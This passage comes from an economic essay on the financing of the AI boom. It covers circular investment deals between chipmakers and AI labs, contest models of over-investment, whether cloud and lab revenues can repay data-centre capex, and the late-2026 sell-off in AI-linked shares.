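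The BIS's wording could refer to layers of legitimate debt or to a borrower pledging the same chips twice, and the two call for different responses. An authority worried about layered debt needs to know who has lent to whom, while lenders need a reliable record of who has a claim on each chip to prevent double pledging.

### A circular deal, step by step

Suppose a chipmaker pays 10 for a tenth of an AI lab, and the lab spends that money on chips that cost the chipmaker 3 to make.

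| Step | Chipmaker's cash | Lab's cash | Effect on the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker buys a stake in the lab | −10 | +10 | Chipmaker owns shares worth 10 |
| Lab buys chips | +10 | −10 | Chipmaker reports revenue of 10, lab owns chips worth 10 |
| Chipmaker pays its production costs | −3 | 0 | Chipmaker reports a gross profit of 7 |
| Total | −3 | 0 | |

The chipmaker ends up with a stake in the lab and 3 less in cash. It reports the same revenue and gross profit as if the lab had raised the money elsewhere. The accounts can be correct, since the chipmaker did deliver the chips. But no money has come from outside the two companies, and someone looking only at the chipmaker's revenue cannot see that.

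Share prices can magnify the effect, because the same payment of 10 can support the valuations of both companies. The chipmaker paid 10 for a tenth of the lab, which values the whole lab at 100. If the chipmaker's shareholders pay 20 times annual profit and expect the lab to place the same order every year, the extra profit of 7, before tax and other costs, adds 140 to the chipmaker's market value.

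If the lab fails a year later, the chipmaker writes off its stake of 10 and loses a customer that was expected to spend 10 a year. The 140 of market value may disappear as well. If an outside investor had funded the lab, the chipmaker would have lost the future orders but not the stake. The lab's creditors may also sell its used chips, which would compete with new ones.

In cash, the chipmaker may have lost only the 3 it spent on production, if it had no other buyer for the chips. But if chips were scarce and another customer would have paid 10, the failed deal cost it the full 10.

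Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced a deal of this kind in November 2025. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity, running on Nvidia's chips, from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Even if both invest the maximum, Anthropic has to find at least $15 billion, half of the commitment, from its customers or other investors. This makes the deal less circular than the worked example. Still, if Anthropic got into trouble, Microsoft and Nvidia could lose money on their Anthropic shares and lose sales at the same time.

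### How common circular deals are

*Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), a BIS bulletin from October, covers more than the few enormous deals that press coverage usually concentrates on. It starts with 1,246 AI firms, from chipmakers to application developers, and combines data on investments with data on who supplies whom. It reports 972 investment relationships between AI firms from 2021 to 2025.

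Deals with at least one AI firm among the investors accounted for 55.2% of the value of investment in AI firms. In 16.1% of these AI-to-AI deals, the investor and target also had a commercial relationship. These circular deals made up 46.4% of the value of AI-to-AI deals, so they were much larger on average than the rest. Multiplying the two shares of value suggests that circular deals accounted for about a quarter of all disclosed investment in AI firms.

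In 64% of the circular cases, the investor supplied the company it invested in, like the chipmaker in the example. In the rest, a customer invested in its supplier or the two companies sold to each other. A customer that finances its supplier raises less concern about inflated sales, because it is not funding purchases of its own products.

These shares probably overstate how much money goes round in a circle. Frost and colleagues called an investment circular if the two firms traded with each other at any time in the five years, even if the deal itself required no purchase. Almost any investment in an AI firm by a chipmaker that sells to most of the industry will meet that definition. They also counted the full value of a funding round even if only one investor had a commercial link to the target, because the data don't show how much each investor paid. A $10 billion round counts in full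 even if a supplier contributed $500 million.

Despite these reservations, suppliers play a large part in financing their customers. The industry has few leading companies, as Global Finance's *AI’s Financial Circle Game* pointed out, so the same companies appear in many of the deals. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in late November, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this was making stress in one area more likely to spread to another.

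### The case for suppliers that finance their customers

Suppliers financed their customers long before the AI boom. Carmakers lend to people who buy their cars, and aircraft manufacturers help airlines pay for planes. Telecoms equipment makers also financed their customers in the 1990s, with much worse results.

Frost and colleagues explain that a supplier can be a good source of finance because it knows how heavily a customer uses its products and how fast the customer's business is growing, which a bank may struggle to find out. Circular relationships also help firms secure critical inputs. A lab that cannot get enough chips may welcome a chipmaker as a shareholder, and the chipmaker then has a reason to help the lab succeed.

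AI companies also have real customers, unlike many of the start-ups that bought each other's advertising in the late 1990s, according to Paulo Carvao, a senior fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School who worked in technology at the time. But he added in the same comment, which Asia Times reprinted, that AI firms' "spending is still outpacing monetization".

A supplier may know its customer better than a bank does, but it also profits from the sale. In the worked example, the chipmaker breaks even if its stake returns 3, as long as it could not have sold the chips to anyone else. An outside investor who paid the same price would need to get back 10. A supplier can therefore profit from backing a lab that other investors would rightly reject, so its willingness to invest is weaker evidence than theirs that the lab is worth the price.

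The weakness matters less when chips are scarce. If the chipmaker can sell everything it makes for cash, investing in a customer costs it as much as it would cost any other investor. Circular deals deserve more suspicion once supply catches up with demand, because a supplier may then use them to keep its sales growing.

### Telling sound deals from unsound ones

The most useful evidence about a circular deal is how much money comes from outside it. If a lab's customers pay it enough to cover its purchases of chips and computing power, a supplier's stake in the lab doesn't matter much. If the lab couldn't keep buying without new money from its suppliers, their sales to it are poor evidence of demand. It also helps to know whether independent investors bought large stakes at the price the supplier paid.

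Whether the chips are busy serving paying customers also helps show whether the lab needed them or ordered them to satisfy an investor. The price matters too, because a supplier could overcharge a customer for chips and compensate by overpaying for the customer's shares, which would raise both the supplier's revenue and the customer's valuation.

Tax specialists think that tax authorities could start asking whether the companies in circular deals count as related, according to Bloomberg Government's *Circular AI Deals Threaten to Trip Transfer Pricing Rules* (2026). Transfer pricing rules require related companies to trade with each other on the terms that independent companies would have agreed, so authorities may end up examining the prices in some of these deals.

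A lender to a data centre vehicle can start by working out how much debt will remain on the first date the tenant may leave. In the earlier example, the vehicle would still owe 65 then. The guarantee covers only a shortfall below 60, so the lenders get all their money back only if the data centre is worth at least 65 without its original tenant. A site with a good power supply and several possible tenants might well be worth that much, but a remote site designed for one company's chips might not. A lender who has assumed that the tenant will stay for 27 years may not have checked what the site would be worth without it.

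## Why competition can push AI firms to over-invest

Debt and outside investors allow AI firms to build more than their earnings could pay for, and Hernández de Cos thinks competition gives them a reason to build so much. In an arms race, each side's spending makes sense given what the other side spends, although both would be better off if they both spent less. Economists study such races with contest models, in which rivals spend money to win a prize and the losers can't recover what they spent.

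### The textbook contest

Suppose n equal firms compete for a prize V, the total the market will pay them before subtracting their investment, and all choose their spending at the same time. If one firm spends x and all the firms together spend X, that firm expects to win a fraction x/X of the prize. This fraction can be its market share or its chance of winning the whole market. The firm's expected profit is V·x/X − x.

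Each extra unit of spending increases the firm's share, but by less and less. The firm stops when the last unit adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings, which happens when V(X − x)/X² = 1. Since the firms are equal, X = nx, and the equation gives three results:

- Each firm spends (n − 1)V/n².
- Together they spend (n − 1)V/n.
- They have V/n left as surplus, the prize minus total spending.

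With a prize of 1,000 and five firms, each firm spends 160. Together they spend 800 and keep 200, or 40 each.

A firm can't raise its expected profit by cutting its spending alone. If it halves its spending to 80 while the other four still spend 160, its expected share drops from 20% to 11% and its profit from 40 to 31. If all five halved their spending, each would earn 120. But any one of them could then earn about 189 by raising its own spending to 246, so an informal agreement to spend less would be fragile.

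Suppose the prize turns out to be only 600. The firms have already spent 800, so they lose 200 between them. Had they known the true prize, they would have spent 480 and kept 120. In this model, competition leaves firms with a thin margin, but they lose money only if the prize falls short of their expectations by a fraction greater than 1/n.

| Number of firms | Spending per firm | Total spending | Surplus | Shortfall in the prize that wipes out the surplus |
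|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 5 | 160 | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 100 | 10% |

### Winner-take-most markets and growing prizes

In some markets, a small lead in spending brings a large lead in sales. Economists represent this by raising each firm's spending to a power r before calculating the shares. With n firms competing for a prize V, total spending is then r(n − 1)V/n. For five firms and a prize of 1,000, raising r from 1 to 1.2 increases total spending from 800 to 960, and at 1.25 the firms spend the entire prize. In the extreme case where the biggest spender takes everything, total spending also equals the prize on average.

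A single winner is a risk for lenders even if the sector as a whole makes money. In the original example, if one of the five firms wins the whole prize of 1,000, it makes a profit of 840 and the other four lose 160 each. Most of the borrowers could then fail even if the sector earned as much as everyone expected.

Weaker firms may stay out of such a race. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) modelled a winner-takes-all contest to build an AI with broad human-level abilities and found that only the most competitive teams would take part. Rivals with unequal costs also spend less in total. Two equal firms would spend 500 between them on a prize of 1,000, but if one had twice the other's costs, they would spend about 444.

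So far the prize has been fixed, and spending has only determined who gets it. In reality, more computing power and better models also attract new customers. Suppose the prize is 40 times the square root of total spending. The firms' joint surplus is largest, at 400, when they spend 400 in total and create a prize of 800. But five competing firms would spend 1,296 and create a prize of 1,440, leaving a surplus of 144. The extra 896 of spending brings in only 640 of revenue. Each firm still finds its own part of that spending worthwhile because some of the revenue it gains comes from its rivals.

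### The BIS model

The BIS economist Rungcharoenkitkul applied this reasoning to AI in *The AI investment race* (2026). In his model, firms compete for a few dominant positions and can commit money early to gain a head start. They finance some of the investment with debt and circular stakes. Because AI hardware is specialised, firms that have to sell it in a bust get low prices, and their losses grow with their debt.

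He calibrated the model to company accounts and disclosed deals. In what he called a conservative baseline, firms invest about 1.5 times the socially efficient amount, so about a third of their spending is excess. The ratio rises to around three where demand is less elastic, meaning lower prices attract few extra sales, so new capacity mostly takes business from rivals. The rush to invest early also makes a bust more likely, and only strong productivity gains from AI can sustain the boom.

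The BIS used the model in Chapter I of its Annual Economic Report to compare two scenarios for cumulative AI capex of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030. In one, firms receive all the revenue they expected from AI. In the other, AI disappoints, productivity drops by half, some partnerships between hyperscalers and AI labs break up, and indebted firms sell assets at fire-sale prices. The sector's surplus, which the BIS defined as revenue minus capex and debt service, shrinks as competition drives capex higher and "could turn negative in adverse scenarios".

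In this exercise, the sector therefore makes a loss only if firms spend heavily and the payoff falls well short of expectations. Halving the payoff is a severe test. In the textbook contest, it would cause a combined loss whenever more than two firms compete, and the five firms in the example would together lose 300. The BIS scenario also combines weak productivity with a breakdown in financing. It would be more useful to know how large a shortfall the firms could absorb if their lenders and partners did not withdraw.

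### Whether AI has only a few winners

The estimate of over-investment depends on the assumption that a few firms will take most of the market. High fixed costs support this assumption, but the BIS said only that the race "may be partly driven by the perception" that few will dominate.

Cloud computing is a less extreme precedent. Funcas' *The AI Gold Rush* (2026) argues that several AI companies may succeed, as several cloud companies did, but that only those that can sustain massive investment will be able to compete. It also points out that infrastructure providers earn money whichever model wins. A hyperscaler whose own model fails can rent its data centres to a more successful lab, whereas a loser in the textbook contest gets nothing back. This protection is much weaker if the whole industry has built too much.

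Copying makes a lasting monopoly in AI models harder to achieve. The Austrian foreign policy institute oiip says open-source models have consistently caught up with the best ones within months. If a lead lasts only months, outspending a rival brings a smaller reward, and firms that understood this would spend less. But executives approve investments based on what they believe at the time, and if they expect lasting dominance but get only a few months' lead, they will have spent too much.

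The evidence that only a few firms will win is stronger for infrastructure, where a newcomer needs enormous amounts of capital, than for models. But the losers in infrastructure can also recover more of their money. I would therefore be sceptical of a single estimate of over-investment for both.

### Why firms keep spending

Executives have described risks similar to those in the contest model. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on an earnings call in July 2024 that the risk of under-investing was "dramatically greater" than the risk of over-investing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but being too slow was the greater risk.

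These statements fit an arms race, but a company with no rivals might also make them if it expected demand to soar. Executives also have to justify the spending to shareholders. Stronger evidence of an arms race would be a firm raising its capex in response to a rival's plans when its own sales forecasts hadn't changed.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) interprets the spending more optimistically. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capex in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are roughly double that. Since the firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, the paper infers from the investment how large a productivity boom they expect. The contest model makes this inference less secure, because high capex can reflect intense competition as well as high hopes for AI. In the model, total spending of 800 could mean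 that five firms expect a prize of 1,000 or that two firms expect one of 1,600.

The stock market has given firms another reason to invest. According to a column in the Malaysian newspaper The Sun, each extra dollar of AI investment added more than a dollar to a company's market value, leaving companies and investors "trapped inside the bubble". Managers may therefore keep building even if they doubt the returns, and even though bond investors now charge them more to borrow.

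Shortages can also make it hard for firms to stop investing. The BIS warned that firms short of electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment may sign long contracts to secure future capacity. A firm that later changes its mind still has to honour them.

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. That proposal depends on OpenAI's rivals joining in, but Anthropic's delay shows that a lab can pause alone, at least briefly.

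Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks and OpenAI proposed limits on capabilities, but neither step cut infrastructure spending. Earlier that month, Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments in a securities filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The delay does little to reduce those commitments.

### Private losses and social waste

Investment that loses money for AI firms can still benefit society. In the example, five firms expected a prize of 1,000, spent 800 and received 600. Customers got the same services for 400 less if the prize shrank because the firms cut their prices, but nobody gained that 400 if it shrank because AI was less useful than expected.

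Customers have already benefited from lower prices. AI World's *The real cost of AI* (2026) reports that the price of frontier-grade AI collapsed in 2025, and attributes this to competition between closely matched rivals. It cites research on British companies by Aghion and colleagues, who found that innovation peaks when competitors are level and falls when one pulls ahead.

But a benefit to customers doesn't rule out waste. Suppose customers paid 600 for services they valued at 900, and firms spent 800 providing them. Customers gain 300 and firms lose 200, so society is 100 better off. If the firms could have provided the same services for 500, they wasted 300, and society could have been 400 better off.

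Duplicated research is one likely source of such waste. Stanford Economic Review (2026) argues that labs replace one another's models before society has made full use of them, and that each lab ignores the profits its rivals lose as a result. But firms may also do too little research, because a lab that makes a discovery can't charge everyone who learns from it. An industry could therefore build too many data centres and still spend too little on some kinds of research.

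The two BIS results measure different things. The surplus in the Annual Economic Report counts what firms earn but not what customers gain, so a price war could make it negative while making society better off. Rungcharoenkitkul makes a stronger claim in his paper by comparing investment with the socially efficient amount. Evidence that AI firms are losing money would support the report's result but would not establish Rungcharoenkitkul's.

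Some of what the firms build, such as buildings and power connections, will be useful to new owners after a bust. In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, the economist Storm expects the end of the boom to be expensive for society as well as investors.

Revenue that AI firms lose by cutting prices hurts their lenders about as much as revenue that never existed. A price war that saves customers 400 also leaves AI firms with 400 less to repay their debts, so it can threaten financial stability even if none of the investment was wasted.

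## Whether AI revenue can repay the investment

Hernández de Cos warned of a bust "should the returns to AI disappoint", but he didn't say how low they would have to be. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues were just as general, writing that the boom's survival "hinges on AI firms meeting high earnings expectations". A rough threshold is easy to calculate from the cost of the equipment, how long it lasts and the return investors want.

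### The profit a data centre has to earn

Suppose a company spends 500 on AI equipment. Straight-line depreciation spreads this cost evenly over the equipment's useful life, so the annual charge is 100 if the equipment lasts five years and about 167 if it lasts three. Investors also expect a return on their 500, because they could have invested it elsewhere. A 10% return adds 50 a year.

| | Five-year life | Three-year life |
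|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | 100 | 167 |
| 10% return on 500 | 50 | 50 |
| Yearly profit needed before these costs | 150 | 217 |

Profit here means revenue minus running costs such as electricity and staff. If running costs are 40% of revenue, the company needs annual revenue of 250 in the first case and 361 in the second.

This method is a little too strict because it requires a return on the full 500 every year, even though the company gradually gets its money back. Repaying a loan of 500 at 10% interest would cost 132 a year over five years, or 201 a year over three.

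Some data centre spending also goes on assets that last longer than chips. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that about three quarters of the company's capex in the September quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026). If 375 of the 500 pays for such equipment and 125 pays for buildings and power connections that last 25 years, the company needs a yearly profit of 130 when the equipment lasts five years and 180 when it lasts three.

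### How long the chips last

In all these versions, shortening the useful life by two years raises the required profit by roughly 40% to 50%. Hernández de Cos said AI's long-term economic effects will depend partly on how fast AI products and infrastructure depreciate.

Companies estimate the useful lives of their servers themselves, and their estimates differ. In January 2025, Amazon cut the estimated life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was developing so fast, while Meta raised the estimate for some of its own to five and a half years.

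Estimates of how long equipment will last affect a company's reported profit, but not how much cash it spends. Microsoft expects capex of about $170 billion in 2026. If three quarters of that goes on short-lived equipment, yearly depreciation is about $26 billion when the equipment is written off over five years and $43 billion when it is written off over three. Microsoft could absorb the difference, since it made an operating profit of $45.9 billion in the September quarter alone, but a neocloud that owns little except chips might not be able to.

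A chip can also keep working long after it has stopped being a good investment. Suppose an old chip brings in 10 a year and uses electricity worth 2. If newer chips do the same work more cheaply and push the market price down to 4, the old chip is still worth running because it earns more than its electricity costs, but it now earns 2 a year after electricity instead of 8. Continued use is therefore weak evidence that old chips will pay for themselves, and the rent they earn is much more informative.

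Rents for computing power were high in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic said that computing power bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than power under its multi-year contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). While capacity is this scarce, owners can still rent out older chips. A glut would lower rents and reduce the number of years a chip is worth running, so anyone who overestimates demand probably overestimates chip lifetimes too.

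### What the cloud businesses earn

The table shows results for the quarter to September 2026.

| | Revenue | Compared with a year earlier | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | $46.0bn | +39% | $17.8bn |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2bn | +48% | n/a |
| Google Cloud | $30.7bn | +103% | $11.1bn |
| Anthropic | $17.0bn | 12 times as much | −$0.6bn |
| OpenAI | $10.0bn | 2.6 times as much | −$10.9bn |

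The AWS figures come from Amazon (2026). Microsoft had never published Azure's quarterly revenue before, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026). Google Cloud roughly tripled its operating profit in a year, according to *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (Xinhua, 2026).

AWS and Google Cloud keep more than a third of their revenue as operating profit after depreciation. Their existing data centres are clearly profitable, at least with the useful lives the companies have chosen for calculating depreciation. It's less clear that their new data centres will be profitable.

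Amazon's accounts allow a crude test. In the twelve months to September, it spent about $211 billion on property and equipment, net of proceeds from sales and incentives. AWS's quarterly operating profit was $6.4 billion higher than a year earlier, or about $26 billion annualised. That increase is 12% of the spending, slightly above the 10% in the example. However, unfinished data centres don't yet generate revenue or depreciate, some of the money went on warehouses and satellites, and older cloud services probably contributed to the increase in profit.

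A better test compares this year's capex with next year's growth. For 2026, Amazon plans capex of $220 billion, Alphabet $200 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion, a total of $590 billion. If every $500 invested must bring in $130 a year in extra profit before depreciation, the three companies need about $153 billion a year. If the equipment lasts only three years, they need $212 billion a year.

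Their three cloud businesses together bring in about $440 billion a year at the current rate, up 56%. If they grew by another 56%, they would add $246 billion of revenue and, after running costs of 40%, $148 billion of profit. That almost covers the investment if the equipment lasts five years, but is 30% too little if it lasts three. If growth slowed to 40%, the extra profit would be about $106 billion, which isn't enough in either case.

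The test understates the return on AI investment by leaving out what AI earns inside the companies' own products, such as Google's search engine and Microsoft's office software. But it also attributes all growth in cloud revenue to AI investment, including growth from ordinary storage and computing, which overstates the return.

The companies also need more revenue each year to repay their growing investment. Alphabet expects its capex to rise to $300 billion in 2027, according to Gerut (2026) in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, and Amazon expects a significant increase too. Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of commitments that stretch past 2031, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, so it can't cut all its spending quickly if growth slows.

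### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's revenue rose by almost 50% in one quarter, from about $6.7 billion to $10 billion, while its operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The adjusted loss fell from 150% of revenue to 109%, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). But these figures imply that total costs rose from about $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion, or about $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. The loss will keep growing until that figure falls below $1.

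OpenAI is still private, so outsiders know its finances mainly through leaks and investor briefings. In October it put its annualised revenue, a full year's sales at the current rate, at about $50 billion. This was $20 billion less than the figure it had given investors a month earlier, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

Anthropic is much closer to covering its costs. In its amended stock market filing of November 2026, it reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarter-on-quarter revenue growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed the expensive short-term computing contracts, but it also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Excluding those charges and share-based pay, it made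 a profit, although the margin fell from 19% to 15%. Most of the $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

The revenue gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts all the sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

Serving customers is already very profitable for Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, it had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on running its models for customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). It spent another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. Anthropic says it makes more than $2 of revenue for every dollar it spends on computing, but these figures give about $1.35, so its ratio must use a narrower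 measure of costs or a different period.

In theory, a lab could stop training new models and keep selling its old ones. It probably couldn't do so for long, because a lead in benchmark tests has a half-life of only six to twelve months, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026). Training is therefore more like an ongoing cost than a one-off investment.

About $70 billion of Anthropic's $895 billion in spending commitments falls due within twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The $895 billion excludes a further estimated $150–175 billion in computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

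Anthropic can manage the first year of payments even if growth slows sharply. If revenue grew by only 10% a quarter, the company would take in about $87 billion over the next four quarters, and it had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the company profitable, citing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half. The later payments are the greater risk, because Anthropic would need a much larger business than it has today to make them.

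### The forecast of $3–4 trillion a year

Hernández de Cos quoted an industry forecast that AI investment will rise from around $500 billion now to $3–4 trillion in 2030, which would require growth of 57% to 68% a year. Neither he nor Aldasoro and colleagues, whose July bulletin he took the figures from, named the forecaster. In 2025, Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, had used the same range for the end of the decade, so the forecast may come from a company that benefits when its customers believe it.

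Other projections are much lower. The OECD's $4.1 trillion projection covers nine companies over five years, while the industry forecast reaches about the same amount in a single year. Aldasoro and colleagues cited a projection that data centre capex will triple by 2030, while the industry forecast has AI investment growing six- to eightfold. Part of the difference may come from the industry forecast's low starting point, since Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft alone plan to spend more than $500 billion in 2026.

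None of these sources gives the revenue that such investment would require, but the earlier method provides an estimate. If investment grew at a steady rate from $500 billion in 2026 to $3.5 trillion in 2030, companies would spend $8.3 trillion over the five years. With the same split between equipment and buildings, 10% return and running costs as before, they would need revenue of about $3.6 trillion in 2030 if equipment lasts five years, or $4.3 trillion if it lasts three.

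The lower figure is about eight times what the three big cloud businesses earn now. Four more years of 56% growth would bring their combined revenue to $2.6 trillion. Other companies would earn some of the remainder, so the forecast isn't absurd, but growth rates normally fall as businesses get larger.

Companies would spend more than two thirds of the $8.3 trillion in 2029 and 2030, before anyone could know whether those data centres would be profitable, so mistakes would be expensive. The forecast is also not evidence of demand, because companies whose revenue disappointed in 2028 would presumably not spend $3.5 trillion in 2030.

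### Why revenue might keep growing

Customers want more computing power than cloud providers can supply. D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said AWS installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers are "gobbling it up". He expects AWS to grow by 40% in each of the next two years and to reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue within five to ten years. Reaching $1 trillion would take growth of about 40% a year for five years or 18% a year for ten.

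Hood likewise said that demand for Microsoft's cloud still exceeds supply, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Microsoft has $677 billion in commercial contracts that it has yet to fulfil, 73% more than a year earlier. AWS has a backlog of $578 billion, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026). A railway company in the 1840s had nothing comparable and had to build its line without knowing whether passengers would come.

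AI is also becoming able to do work that companies already pay for. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. If agents keep improving, AI firms can compete for the money that companies now spend on wages and contractors, which is far more than they spend on software.

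This is the strongest reason to think past revenue is a poor guide to future revenue. But the index measures only the quality of the work, and a lab's revenue also depends on the price it can charge. If a client pays a freelancer 500 for a project that an AI agent can do for 20 in computing costs, a lab with no rivals could charge nearly 500. Competition among several equally good labs would push the price towards 20, and the client would keep most of the savings.

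### Why it might fall short

AI companies are already cutting prices. OpenAI recovered ground in 2026 partly through "aggressive price cuts", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic said that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That reduction was small compared with the $5.4 billion growth in its revenue.

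Amazon's figures for Bedrock, its service for running AI models, suggest a larger fall. The number of tokens processed, which are small units of text, grew almost 17-fold in a year, while spending by Fortune 500 companies grew almost sevenfold. If other customers' spending grew similarly, revenue per token fell by about 60%. Part of this fall may reflect a shift to cheaper models. Microsoft said prices for high-quality models had been higher than it expected.

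Lower prices do little harm if costs fall as fast, but the owner of a data centre has already paid for the chips. In the first example, the company needed sales of 250 to cover running costs of 100 and earn a profit of 150 before depreciation. If prices drop by 20% and it sells no more than before, that profit falls to 100, which just covers depreciation over five years and leaves nothing for investors. If depreciation is spread over three years instead, the company makes a loss.

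Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the labs can charge. Amazon already sells access to two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, on Bedrock, alongside models from OpenAI and Anthropic. PitchBook thinks open-weight models are closing the gap on benchmarks but don't replace the support and integration that keep large companies loyal. Jassy expects six to eight comparable frontier models within two to three years, with most companies using several. That would suit a cloud company like Amazon better than the labs.

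Some of the cloud providers' revenue also comes from AI companies that spend their investors' money. Even if OpenAI's entire third-quarter loss of $10.9 billion had gone to AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, it would have been only about 10% of their combined revenue, but 28% of the increase in that revenue over the past year. Smaller AI start-ups add to this investor-funded spending. Anthropic roughly broke even, so it can pay most of its bills with its customers' money.

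The cloud companies' future revenue depends more heavily on the labs. Anthropic alone has pledged $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. That is equal to almost a third of the combined AWS and Microsoft backlogs, although some of the money will go to Alphabet and SpaceXAI. Anthropic must pay much of it even if its customers use its models very little. Most of those customers can cut their usage or leave at short notice, and in June they had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future business.

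## The AI-linked stock rally and the sell-off that followed

Investors price AI-linked shares every trading day, though nobody will know for years whether AI earns enough to repay the investment. In mid-September 2026, a few days after Hernández de Cos spoke in Mumbai, the BIS judged in its Quarterly Review that the global rally in these shares was becoming more vulnerable. The Nasdaq Composite, a US share index dominated by technology companies, reached a record in October but had fallen about 12% by 5 November.

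### What a share price assumes

A share gives its owner a claim on a company's future profits. Investors discount those profits because they arrive later and are uncertain. The discount rate is the yearly return investors demand, which is the interest rate on safe government bonds plus a premium for risk. If the rate is r, the present value of a payment due in t years is its amount divided by (1 + r)^t, and the share price is the sum of these present values for all future years.

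Suppose a company earned 10 per share this year and pays all its earnings to shareholders. Investors expect earnings to grow 20% a year for five years and 3% a year after that. At a discount rate of 9%, the share is worth 345, or 34.5 times this year's earnings. This multiple is called the price/earnings (P/E) ratio. The table shows what happens to the price if investors change their minds.

| Expected growth in the first five years | Discount rate | Share price | Change |
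|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 345 | |
| 10% | 9% | 231 | −33% |
| 20% | 10% | 293 | −15% |
| 10% | 10% | 197 | −43% |

Halving the expected growth rate cuts the price by a third, even though the company is profitable and investors still expect its earnings to rise by 61% in five years. About 80% of the original price came from earnings more than five years away, so good results this year do little to support the price. The price of a company that reinvests most of its earnings, as the hyperscalers do, depends even more on earnings far in the future.

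A higher discount rate lowers a stock's price even without bad news about the company. In October, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), two economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), warned in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* that weak AI profits could trigger a correction and that rising government bond yields could also depress the value of AI-related assets.

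### How the BIS's view changed

The Quarterly Review covers financial markets in its March, September and December editions. The BIS says it leaves them out of the June edition because that edition comes out so close to the Annual Economic Report.

In September 2025, AI was mainly a reason for optimism. The BIS (2025) reported that US shares had reached record highs and that large technology companies had done especially well, thanks to strong earnings and enthusiasm about AI. The dangers it emphasised were government debt and trade conflicts. High share prices "sit oddly" with worries about public finances, according to Central Banking's *BIS warns of elevated equity prices amid ‘sanguine’ markets*. Hyun Song Shin, the head of the BIS's monetary and economic department, told reporters that markets were "vulnerable to repricing from bad news" (Hindustan Times, *Mkt rally conceals deep cracks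 in world economy, BIS warns*, 2025).

The BIS's *Volatility challenges risk-taking* (December 2025) traced some of that autumn's market swings to doubts about whether data centres would be profitable. It also reported that the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) made up nearly 35% of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, up from about 20% in November 2022. Other technology companies' share had risen from 10% to about 15%.

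A saver with 100 in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 therefore had about 50 in technology shares, up from 30 three years earlier. If the seven largest fell by 20% and every other share stayed the same, the index would lose 7%. The seven also made up close to a quarter of global share benchmarks, which supports Hernández de Cos's point that a fall in US shares would affect investors everywhere. Their weight is only a rough measure of dependence on AI, because the group includes Apple and Tesla but not Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build data centres.

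The P/E ratios of the seven companies were approaching the top tenth of their historical range. The BIS noted that their earnings had also grown strongly, so the rally reflected profits as well as optimism. Other technology companies had weaker profit records but even higher ratios.

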